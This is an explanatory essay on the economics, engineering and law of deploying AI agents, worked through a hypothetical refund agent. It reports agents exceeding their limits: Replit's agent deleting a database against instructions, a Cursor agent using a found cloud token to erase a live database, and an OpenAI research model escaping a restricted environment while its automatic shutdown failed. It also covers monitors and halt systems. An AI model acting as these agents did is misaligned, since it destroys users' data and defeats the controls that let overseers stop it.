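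Firms may find it hard to pay people to stay alert, a problem Wharton's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep checkers alert rises sharply as AI errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm might then drop human review and accept occasional failures, delay using the AI, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

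In the refund example, suppose careful checking takes a reviewer $1 of effort, and the firm pays a bonus for each case that turns out right. With an error rate of 1%, careful checking raises the chance of the bonus by only 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to make the effort worthwhile. The firm would pay it on almost every case. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be at least $1,250. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of motivating careful checking grows without limit as AI accuracy improves, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work.

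The paper proposes auditing reviewers with planted cases. If the refund firm planted one error in every 20 cases and paid only for catching those, a $25 bonus would cover the effort. The cost would stay at about $1 a case no matter how good the agent became, as long as reviewers couldn't tell which errors were planted.

### Checking as a bottleneck

Several economists now argue that checking will limit how much firms gain from AI. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result barely falls because it depends on human time. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can still rationally deploy an agent without checking its work if other people bear much of the harm.

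The refund firm would need about 240 clerks to review each of its million cases for two and a half minutes, compared with 960 to handle every case themselves. Reviewing 10% of the cases would take 24 clerks. Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future reviewers will come from, since people learn to judge work partly by doing it. Clerks who spent years on refunds can spot an odd one, but the firm will train few new clerks once the agent handles nearly every refund.

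Better accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors, because people tend to do more of a task when it costs less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by 50%.

Related work starts from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, like the success rates in the step formula, so one weak step can spoil the product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares this to a cook who follows only most of a recipe. If one step of a ten-step refund goes right only 90% of the time, at most 90% of refunds will be right, even if the other nine steps are perfect.

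Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one step has more time for the others. Suppose a clerk spends a minute on each of ten steps and gets each wrong 0.2% of the time, so about 2% of cases contain an error. If an agent takes over one step, the clerk has 11% more time for each of the other nine. If that cuts the clerk's errors in proportion, those nine steps go wrong in about 1.6% of cases. The agent could then get its step wrong 0.38% of the time, almost twice as often as the clerk did, without raising the overall error rate. A firm that judged each step separately would wrongly reject that agent. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb find that automating several steps together may be profitable even when automating any one of them alone is not.

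Handovers also cost money. A clerk might be better than the agent at working out the refund amount, but a clerk who does only that step still has to read the whole case. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a firm may do better to give the AI an unbroken chain of steps, including some that people do better. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. The refund firm should probably let the agent do the earlier steps without interruption and check the case once, just before the agent sends the money.

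### Whether cheap AI checking removes the bottleneck

If an AI can check the work, human time may not be the limit. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't drop during long sessions. Anthropic reports that automatic checking matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Users at business customers that adopted it completed about 25% more code changes.

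Suppose an AI check costs the refund firm $0.05 a case and prevents 80% of the loss. Checking every case this way would reduce the firm's total cost to $0.61 a case, compared with $0.85 when staff check the riskiest 10%. Adding human review of the riskiest 10% would then cost $0.10 a case and prevent only about $0.09 of loss, so the firm could drop the human review.

Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker gives false confidence because it tends to share the blind spots of the AI it is checking. Evidence that different models often choose the same wrong answer supports this objection. If the checker caught 80% of the loss from ordinary errors but only 20% of the loss from severe harms, an expected loss of $0.46 per case would remain, and checking the riskiest 10% of cases by hand would again be worth the cost.

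AI reviewers can also become less careful when they expect few errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check the nine figures in each of a set of short briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it missed none. Lijo tested only one model, but a firm that tells its reviewer how reliable the agent is could easily cause the same problem.

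The refund firm should add the AI check anyway, because at five cents a case it pays for itself if it catches 7% of the loss. The firm should keep some human review until tests on planted cases of severe harm show that the AI check catches those too. A payment to a fraudster may look exactly like a normal refund, whereas dangerous computer commands are often recognisable from their text.

Bastani and Cachon's advice helps with both kinds of checker. They prefer an AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others to one that is equally reliable on all of them, because people then know which tasks to check.

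### When to buy another nine

A firm should pay for another nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, as long as it costs less than the loss it removes. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, argues that past some point more reliability makes a service worse for its users, because it slows down new features and people on a patchy mobile network can't notice the difference. *Availability and Reliability*, an online handbook page, repeats the chapter's example of a service that earns $1 million a year. Improving its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% wins back 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, so the improvement isn't worth buying if it costs more.

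Each further nine removes a tenth as much loss as the one before. For the refund agent without any checking, the values are:

| Improvement | Loss removed per month |
|---|---|
| Severe harms from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | $450,000 |
| Ordinary errors from 1% to 0.1% | $270,000 |
| Severe harms from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | $45,000 |
| Ordinary errors from 0.1% to 0.01% | $27,000 |

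If every nine takes the same work, as Karpathy suggested, and costs $100,000 a month, the firm should buy only the first nine of each kind. A firm with ten times as many cases should buy all four nines, because each removes ten times as much loss. A developer that sells the agent to ten refund firms is in the same position, so it can afford improvements that none of its customers would pay for alone.

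Checking cases and improving the agent each reduce the value of the other. If staff already check the riskiest 10% of cases and catch 56% of severe harms, the first nine against severe harms is worth $198,000 a month instead of $450,000. Once the firm has bought the first nine of each kind, expected loss falls to $0.08 a case. Checking the riskiest 10% would then cost an average of $0.10 a case and prevent less than $0.05 of that loss. The firm should therefore estimate the value of checking and a better agent together, or it may pay twice to prevent the same harms.

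An extra nine of reliability also lowers the chance that a regulator stops the agent. If one more nine against severe harms cut the yearly chance of a two-month suspension from 10% to 1%, that reduction would be worth an extra $52,000 a month. This is more than the $45,000 of direct harm that the second nine removes, so a firm that counted only the harms would turn down a nine worth buying.

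## Limiting damage and watching the failure rate after release

Besides improving the agent so that it fails less often, the refund firm can reduce the cost of each failure and stop a run of failures early. Most of the methods come from ordinary reliability engineering and deal with accidental errors. They work less well against fraudsters, who look for gaps in the limits.

### Caps, holds and confirmations

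A cap on what the agent can do reduces severity. Suppose severe harms follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the earlier example, with an average of $50,000 and a few costing millions. If the firm limits what the agent can pay out and how many customer records it can open, so that no severe harm can cost more than c dollars, the average cost becomes

50,000 − 40,000 × (10,000/c)^0.25

A $100,000 limit lowers the average to about $27,500. Only one severe harm in 18 would have cost more than $100,000, but those few are so expensive that the limit removes 45% of the expected loss. It helps even more in bad years, cutting the 1-in-200-year loss from about $38 million to about $4.4 million.

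A bug that pays the same customer $90 a thousand times never exceeds the limit on single refunds, so the firm also needs limits per customer and per hour across all copies of the agent. The payment software should enforce these limits, since an agent can ignore its instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a database. Legitimate refunds above the single-refund limit have to go to clerks, at an extra $3.45 each. That limit saves about $225,000 a month before the clerks' cost, so it saves money overall as long as it diverts fewer than about 6.5% of refunds.

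Making actions reversible also reduces the severity of errors. If the firm holds each payment for a day before sending it, staff who find a fault after six hours can cancel every wrong payment it has caused. Customers wait a day longer, but few will notice because card refunds already take several days. Looking up an order changes nothing, and a clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry, but nobody can take back bank details that the agent has sent to a stranger.

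Asking for confirmation before an irreversible step makes errors less frequent. Just before the eighth step, the agent could show the customer the amount and the last digits of the account and ask for a yes. If 5% of customers never answer and their cases go to clerks, this costs about $0.17 a case, so it has to prevent at least 22% of the $0.80 expected loss to be worthwhile. It will probably do that only if the firm reserves it for large refunds and changed accounts, because people who see the same question every time stop reading it. The agent must also be unable to skip the confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

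### Why two checks are worse than they look

Suppose the firm puts two checks between the agent and the payment, and each misses 10% of severe harms. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of severe harms get past both. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as an order record that is itself wrong. Then 2% of severe harms get past both checks for that reason. Each check also independently misses another 8%, which adds 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, for a total of about 2.6%.

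A third check of the same quality would cut the combined miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if all misses were independent. With the shared cause, it would cut the rate only from 2.6% to about 2.05%, and no number of further checks would bring it below 2%.

Engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the majority answer is used, in the hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests,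 the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

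Attending the same university didn't explain the common faults, because they turned up at both universities. Roughly half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested only one problem, with short programs. They concluded that voting is less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, though it still has some value.

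The 2026 repeat with AI coding agents gave a similar result. Among the 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Majority voting mostly removed the rare disasters. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three. Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake, and voting can't correct a mistake that all three programs in a group share.

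*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions gave 43% of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and under 30% when all three came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

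So the refund firm should choose a second check that works differently from the first. If an AI model reads the agent's reasoning, the other check could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the refund with the bank's record of what the customer paid. The firm also shouldn't treat agreement between two models as proof that a case went well. Knight and Leveson pointed out that comparing two programs' outputs can't reveal a fault that both share, though some engineers in the 1980s argued that programs could test each other this way on huge numbers of inputs without anyone working out the right answers.

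### Falling back to people

Disagreement is still useful as a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two control programs disagreed. In both cases, the system could be made safe without anyone knowing which program was wrong.

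For a single refund, the safe state is an unpaid case waiting for a clerk. This works well for a few doubtful cases a day, but not for all cases at once, just as a hundred robotaxis stopping together blocked the roads in Wuhan. If the agent stopped, about 33,000 new cases would still arrive each day. The 24 clerks who review the riskiest 10% could handle about 1,200 of those themselves, and the rest would pile up.

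A previous version of the agent is a much cheaper fallback than clerks. If an update caused the fault, the firm can switch back within minutes and lose only the update's improvements. Clerks then have to cover only the faults that a rollback can't fix, such as those caused by a change in the format of the order records.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release reduces the number of cases a faulty update can reach. Suppose the firm gives a new version 1% of cases for a week, then 10% for a week, then all of them. If an update makes severe harms a hundred times as frequent, they occur in one of every 1,000 cases. With about 2,300 cases, the 1% stage would then have a 90% chance of including at least one severe harm. The chance is only 2.3% for a good version, so the firm can reasonably withdraw an update after a single severe harm at this stage.

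A fault that makes severe harms ten times as frequent would show up in the 1% stage only about a fifth of the time. The 10% stage handles about 23,000 cases. If the firm withdraws an update after two severe harms there, it will catch such a fault 68% of the time and wrongly withdraw a good version 2.3% of the time. A fault that doubles the rate will usually get through both stages.

Staging helps most when harms take time to come to light. Suppose customers need two days to notice a wrong payment, and a fault raises the rate of severe harms a hundredfold. At full release, the fault causes 67 more severe harms before the first complaint. If the agent handles only 1% of cases, it causes fewer than one in that time. Staging would help much less if the firm saw each harm as it happened, because an alarm set to go off at the third harm would allow three harms at any volume.

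Staging also delays good updates. If a new version would cut severe harms tenfold, a benefit worth $450,000 a month, the two-week schedule loses about $200,000 of that. Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. That decision is easier to make well if the firm writes down these minimums before the pilot starts.

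### Error budgets and alarms

Operators of large online services commonly decide how many failures are too many by setting a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treating the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy from Google for a service with a million requests every four weeks, which has a budget of 1,000 errors. Because changes cause about 70% of the service's outages, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches if the service exceeds its budget, until it is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the root cause.

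A team can act before its error budget runs out. Real Python's *error budget* describes alarms based on the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 10, a four-week budget lasts less than three days. Google Cloud describes escalating responses that a team writes down in advance. An automatic alert comes first, then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help, and if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the engineers block releases.

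An error budget suits the refund agent's ordinary errors because there are so many, about 333 a day with a standard deviation of about 18. A control chart plots each day's count and triggers an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 388. If the error rate rose from 1% to 1.3%, the chart would almost certainly show it within a day.

Severe harms are too rare for a monthly error budget to work well. If the firm set the budget at ten, its planned monthly average, an agent performing as planned would still exceed it in 42% of months. A budget of 17 would cut that to 1.4%, but the firm might wait most of a month to learn that the rate had doubled. Freezing updates also wouldn't fix a fault in the agent already released, so exceeding the budget for severe harms should trigger a rollback.

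A sequential test makes better use of each harm. It compares two explanations of the record so far, for example that severe harms are arriving at the planned ten a month or at three times that rate. After k harms in t months, the evidence for the tripled rate is

3^k × e^(−20t)

Each harm triples this number, and each quiet day shrinks it by about half. The firm stops the agent if the number passes 20, which would happen after three severe harms in the first eleven hours, four in the first two days or ten in the first twelve days. If the true rate is ten a month, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it, whereas with an ordinary test that chance grows with repeated checking. If the rate has tripled, the alarm typically comes after about eight days and eight harms.

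The test works best for faults present from the start. After several quiet months the number is close to zero, so a new fault would take a long time to raise it. The usual remedy is to reset the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The firm then gets an occasional false alarm, but it notices new faults quickly.

The firm should write down the stopping rule before release, including who can stop the agent and what evidence is needed to restart it. Without a written rule, a manager with a monthly savings target can always attribute five severe harms in one morning to bad luck and leave the agent running, and it may cause several more by the afternoon.

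### What each hour costs

If a fault raises the agent's severe-harm rate a hundredfold, the agent causes about 33 severe harms a day, or one every 43 minutes. The total damage then depends almost entirely on how long the fault lasts.

| Time until the agent stops | Severe harms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0.01 | about $700 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | $35,000 |
| 1 day | 33 | $1.7 million |
| 1 week | 233 | $11.7 million |
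| 2 months | 2,000 | $100 million |

The last row is realistic, given that Anthropic took two months to find and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The time includes the wait until a harm becomes visible and the time people then take to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. The wait is probably the longest part at most firms, and a faster off switch doesn't shorten it.

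Clerks reading 100 random cases a day would find one that the fault had spoiled only about every ten days. An AI check on every case would detect the fault much sooner, even if it caught only 20% of severe harms, too few to be much use as a filter. It would catch six or seven a day during the fault, compared with one every two weeks in normal times. If it also wrongly flagged one safe case in a thousand, staff would have to look through about 33 false flags a day, which would take an hour or two. The firm can also watch signs that don't depend on finding harms, such as total payouts per hour or the share of refunds going to newly changed accounts.

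### OpenAI's halt system

A quick alarm isn't enough to limit damage. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. With the refund firm's hundredfold fault, a delay that long would cost about $190,000.

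In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, OpenAI expects teams to pause any flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November, the company described the tool that now carries out the stopping. *Control Room* is a central system that tracks the jobs running models across OpenAI's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

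凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that every time a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores recent permissions to save time, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again, the same principle that Swedish railway signals followed when they turned red.

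The refund firm would not get this protection by buying OpenAI's models, because Control Room covers research jobs, and customer services have separate arrangements. According to *misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for firms that build on its models, OpenAI can block further output on some kinds of connection but can only send an alert on others, and one kind has no coverage. Setting up the alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping, so the firm has to build its own stop switch.

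The guide also tells firms to halt further actions after a blocked request and not to retry automatically. If a refund agent stops after sending the money but before updating the ledger, an automatic retry could pay the customer twice. The firm needs a list of half-finished cases and a clerk to close them.

### The price of stopping

OpenAI estimates that monitoring an agent takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. If all of the refund agent's $0.40 running cost were computing, similar monitoring would cost $0.08 a case, or $80,000 a month. In the earlier example, a faulty update arrives one month in ten and causes 100 severe harms, at an average cost of $500,000 a month across all months. Monitoring that let the firm stop the agent after 80 harms instead of 100 would save an average of $100,000 a month, which is more than the monitoring would cost.

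If clerks could take over at once, stopping the agent would cost the firm about $4,800 an hour in lost savings. Each extra hour with a hundredfold fault costs about $69,000, so the firm should stop the agent whenever there is more than about a 7% chance that an alarm for such a fault is real. OpenAI's rule of pausing first therefore makes sense for large faults. A tenfold fault costs only about $6,300 an hour, so the firm should stop the agent only if it is at least 77% sure the fault is real, and it can usually investigate first.

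These thresholds assume the firm has spare clerks, but it has few. Google divides the cost of reliability into spare equipment and the features that engineers don't build because they are working on reliability. The refund firm's equivalent of spare equipment is clerks on standby, and paying 960 of them to wait for a fault would use up everything the agent saves. Without them, the firm loses less money during a halt, but customers wait for refunds, and some will complain or dispute the charge with their bank.

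Freezing updates delays improvements along with faults. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests agreeing first to spend a larger share of the team's time on reliability. The refund firm might take a milder step, such as lowering the agent's payment cap or sending only gift-card refunds to clerks, while staff look for the cause. That works only if the log shows which kind of case is going wrong, so the firm should record the payment method, refund size and agent version for every case from the first day.

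## Working out who is liable when an agent causes harm

Limits, checks and alarms reduce severe harms, but the refund firm still expects some. Suppose a fraudster poses as a customer and the agent reveals the real customer's bank details. The fraudster takes $50,000 from the customer's account, and the bank refuses to refund it. The customer bears the loss unless a legal rule or a contract shifts it to someone else.

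The fraudster, who gave the agent its instruction, owes the money under any legal system, but victims seldom recover much from fraudsters. The customer could instead sue the firm, which operates the agent, or the developer, which built it. The customer has a contract with the firm but probably not with the developer, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract. The customer will therefore usually sue the firm, which can then try to recover the money from the developer.

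### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a negligent party has to pay for the harm that the failure caused. The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from the US judge Learned Hand, who ruled in 1947 on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

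B < P × L

Precautions rarely prevent every harm, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The refund firm already uses this test to decide which cases staff should check. The legal version also counts losses to other people, which the firm might otherwise leave out.

In the earlier example, the riskiest 10% of cases have an expected loss of $5.60 each. A $1 check that catches 80% of the loss prevents $4.48, so the firm would be negligent to skip it. The other 90% of cases have an expected loss of about $0.27 each, and checking one prevents only about $0.21, so the firm can reasonably leave them unchecked. The firm would owe the customer the $50,000 lost to the fraudster if the request was in the risky group and nobody checked it, but probably nothing if the request was in the other group.

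The standard of care rises when precautions get cheaper. If an AI check costs $0.05 a case and also catches 80% of the loss, the firm should run it on the low-risk cases too. When reviewers are ineffective, the firm has less duty to check the agent's work, but it may still have to take other precautions. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, a $1 check on a risky case prevents only $0.76 of loss. But giving that case to a clerk costs $3.60 more than using the agent and prevents about $4.95 of loss, provided that clerks find the risky cases no harder than others. The firm would then be negligent to use the agent on risky cases.

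Courts rarely do this arithmetic. They usually ask what a reasonable person or firm would have done, and the formula is one way to make that question precise. The firm also holds nearly all the evidence on harm rates and catch rates, which is a practical problem for the customer.

### How strict liability changes care and use

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its agent causes however careful it was. The table compares the two rules with having no liability. For simplicity, it assumes that every loss initially falls on customers, that victims always claim, and that courts apply the Hand formula correctly. A negligent firm pays only for the losses that the missing checks would have prevented.

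| Rule | Firm's cost per case without checks | Firm's cost per case, checking the riskiest 10% | Loss per case left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Negligence | $0.85 | $0.50 | $0.35 |
| Strict liability | $1.20 | $0.85 | none |

The last column assumes that the firm chooses whichever option is cheaper for it. With no liability, it skips the checks. Under either of the other rules, it checks the riskiest cases.

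The rules differ in how much they encourage firms to use agents, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Suppose the firm could also use its agent to pursue small shipping disputes that clerks never had time for, each worth $0.70 to the firm. Handling a dispute costs $0.85 in total, including the harm. Under negligence the firm pays only $0.50 of that, so it pursues the disputes even though each one costs $0.15 more than it is worth. Under strict liability it pays the full $0.85, so it does not pursue them.

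Strict liability can also discourage good uses of agents if it covers only harm caused by agents. Suppose another firm's agent, including checks, costs $0.20 less per case to run than its clerks, and causes an expected loss of $0.35 per case, compared with $0.65 for the clerks. Counting both running costs and losses, the agent is better by $0.50 per case. If the firm had to pay for all the agent's harms but none of the clerks', the agent would cost it $0.15 more per case, and it would keep the clerks even though they cause more harm.

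Both rules also work less well when victims don't file claims. Few customers will sue over a $30 error, so the firm may never pay for most of the 10,000 ordinary errors its agent makes each month.

### What courts have decided

The leading case on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

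Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

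The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests how a court might treat a negligence claim against the refund firm. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal could not weigh the airline's precautions against their cost. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. If firms don't explain what they did to prevent errors, negligence comes close to strict liability.

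US law could reach the same result through agency, the rules on when one party's acts bind another. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, explains that apparent authority arises when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the business did, that an agent may act for it. A customer who deals with a refund agent on a business's own website can readily argue that the agent had apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* adds that customers who rely on a chatbot's promise can't tell whether the business authorised it.

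A Chinese court reached a different result for a general chatbot, which had told a user about a university campus that did not exist and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if its information was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and harm. The court also held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for its developer. The judgment is now final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The two results may be compatible, since Air Canada had used its chatbot to explain its own rules to its own customers.

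In May 2026 the Munich regional court went further than Moffatt, holding Google directly liable for AI summaries in its search results that had linked two publishers to scams (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and ordered the company not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land, one of its reasons was that the victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

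The most important 2026 ruling on an agent's actions, rather than its words, is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. In March, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the user's permission doesn't override the merchant's prohibition, as the lawyer Patel explains. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

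The ruling covers only access under the federal hacking law and its California counterpart. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the assistant does. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its own users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does enough to help its users could become the legally relevant actor, though nobody knows how much help is enough.

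Developers can already face claims directly in some settings. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a seller of applicant-screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers using it. This route is more promising for people harmed by a developer's product than a negligence claim for financial loss, but it depends on discrimination law.

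### What US legislation settles

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section doesn't create strict liability. The state's general duty of ordinary care still applies, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. The refund firm could argue that the customer had given the fraudster a password, for example, but not that the agent acted on its own.

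When a case has several defendants, the outcome will depend on how the court divides fault among them. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a login credential. While searching through other files, it found a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting and used it to erase the storage volume holding the live database. A court could consider whether PocketOS was at fault for leaving the token within reach, Cursor for what it allowed the agent to do without asking, and Anthropic for the model's behaviour.

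US law also covers contracts that software makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of the agents' actions. The narrower federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

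The state act also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a customer types the wrong account number and the refund agent offers no chance to correct it, the customer may be able to undo the transaction by promptly telling the firm. So asking customers to confirm the account number before a payment can also protect the firm legally.

These acts date from 1999 and 2000, and they don't settle what happens when an agent follows its instructions badly. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that books a flight meeting every stated requirement but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. The passenger might call the purchase unauthorised because a workable connection was an unstated condition. Records may not help resolve a dispute. Fortune (2026) describes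 a case in which the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records of a purchase, but none of the records links the charge to the user's instruction not to buy. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill on agents that act for users.

### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law on defective products and explicitly counts software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8 of that year. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

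Several provisions suit AI agents well:

- Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. If a defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Courts can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A developer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after release, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control.
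- Contracts can't limit what the injured person can recover.

The developer may not be the only defendant. A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product or substantially modifies it, so the refund firm might qualify if it rebranded the agent. But manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers will probably rely on this defense often, because their models' rare failures are hard to find by testing.

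The directive would still do little for the customer who lost $50,000. It covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble excludes purely financial losses and invasions of privacy unless they result from one of those kinds of damage. It would cover the loss of family photos that an agent wiped, but not a leak of bank details. The customer would need to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact, or bring a national negligence claim.

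The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such negligence claims easier. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of financial harm therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

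### Caps, indemnities and defendants who can't pay

Once the refund firm has paid the customer, its contract with the developer determines how much it can recover from the developer. Most such contracts cap the developer's liability. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that found a standard cap of twelve months' fees.

If the agent's whole $0.40 running cost were the developer's fee, the refund firm's cap would be $4.8 million. That would cover most of the $5 million cost of a faulty update that caused 100 severe harms, but only an eighth of the $38 million that the firm could lose in a 1-in-200 year with heavy-tailed harms. A smaller firm with 10,000 cases a month would have a cap of $48,000, less than the cost of one average severe harm.

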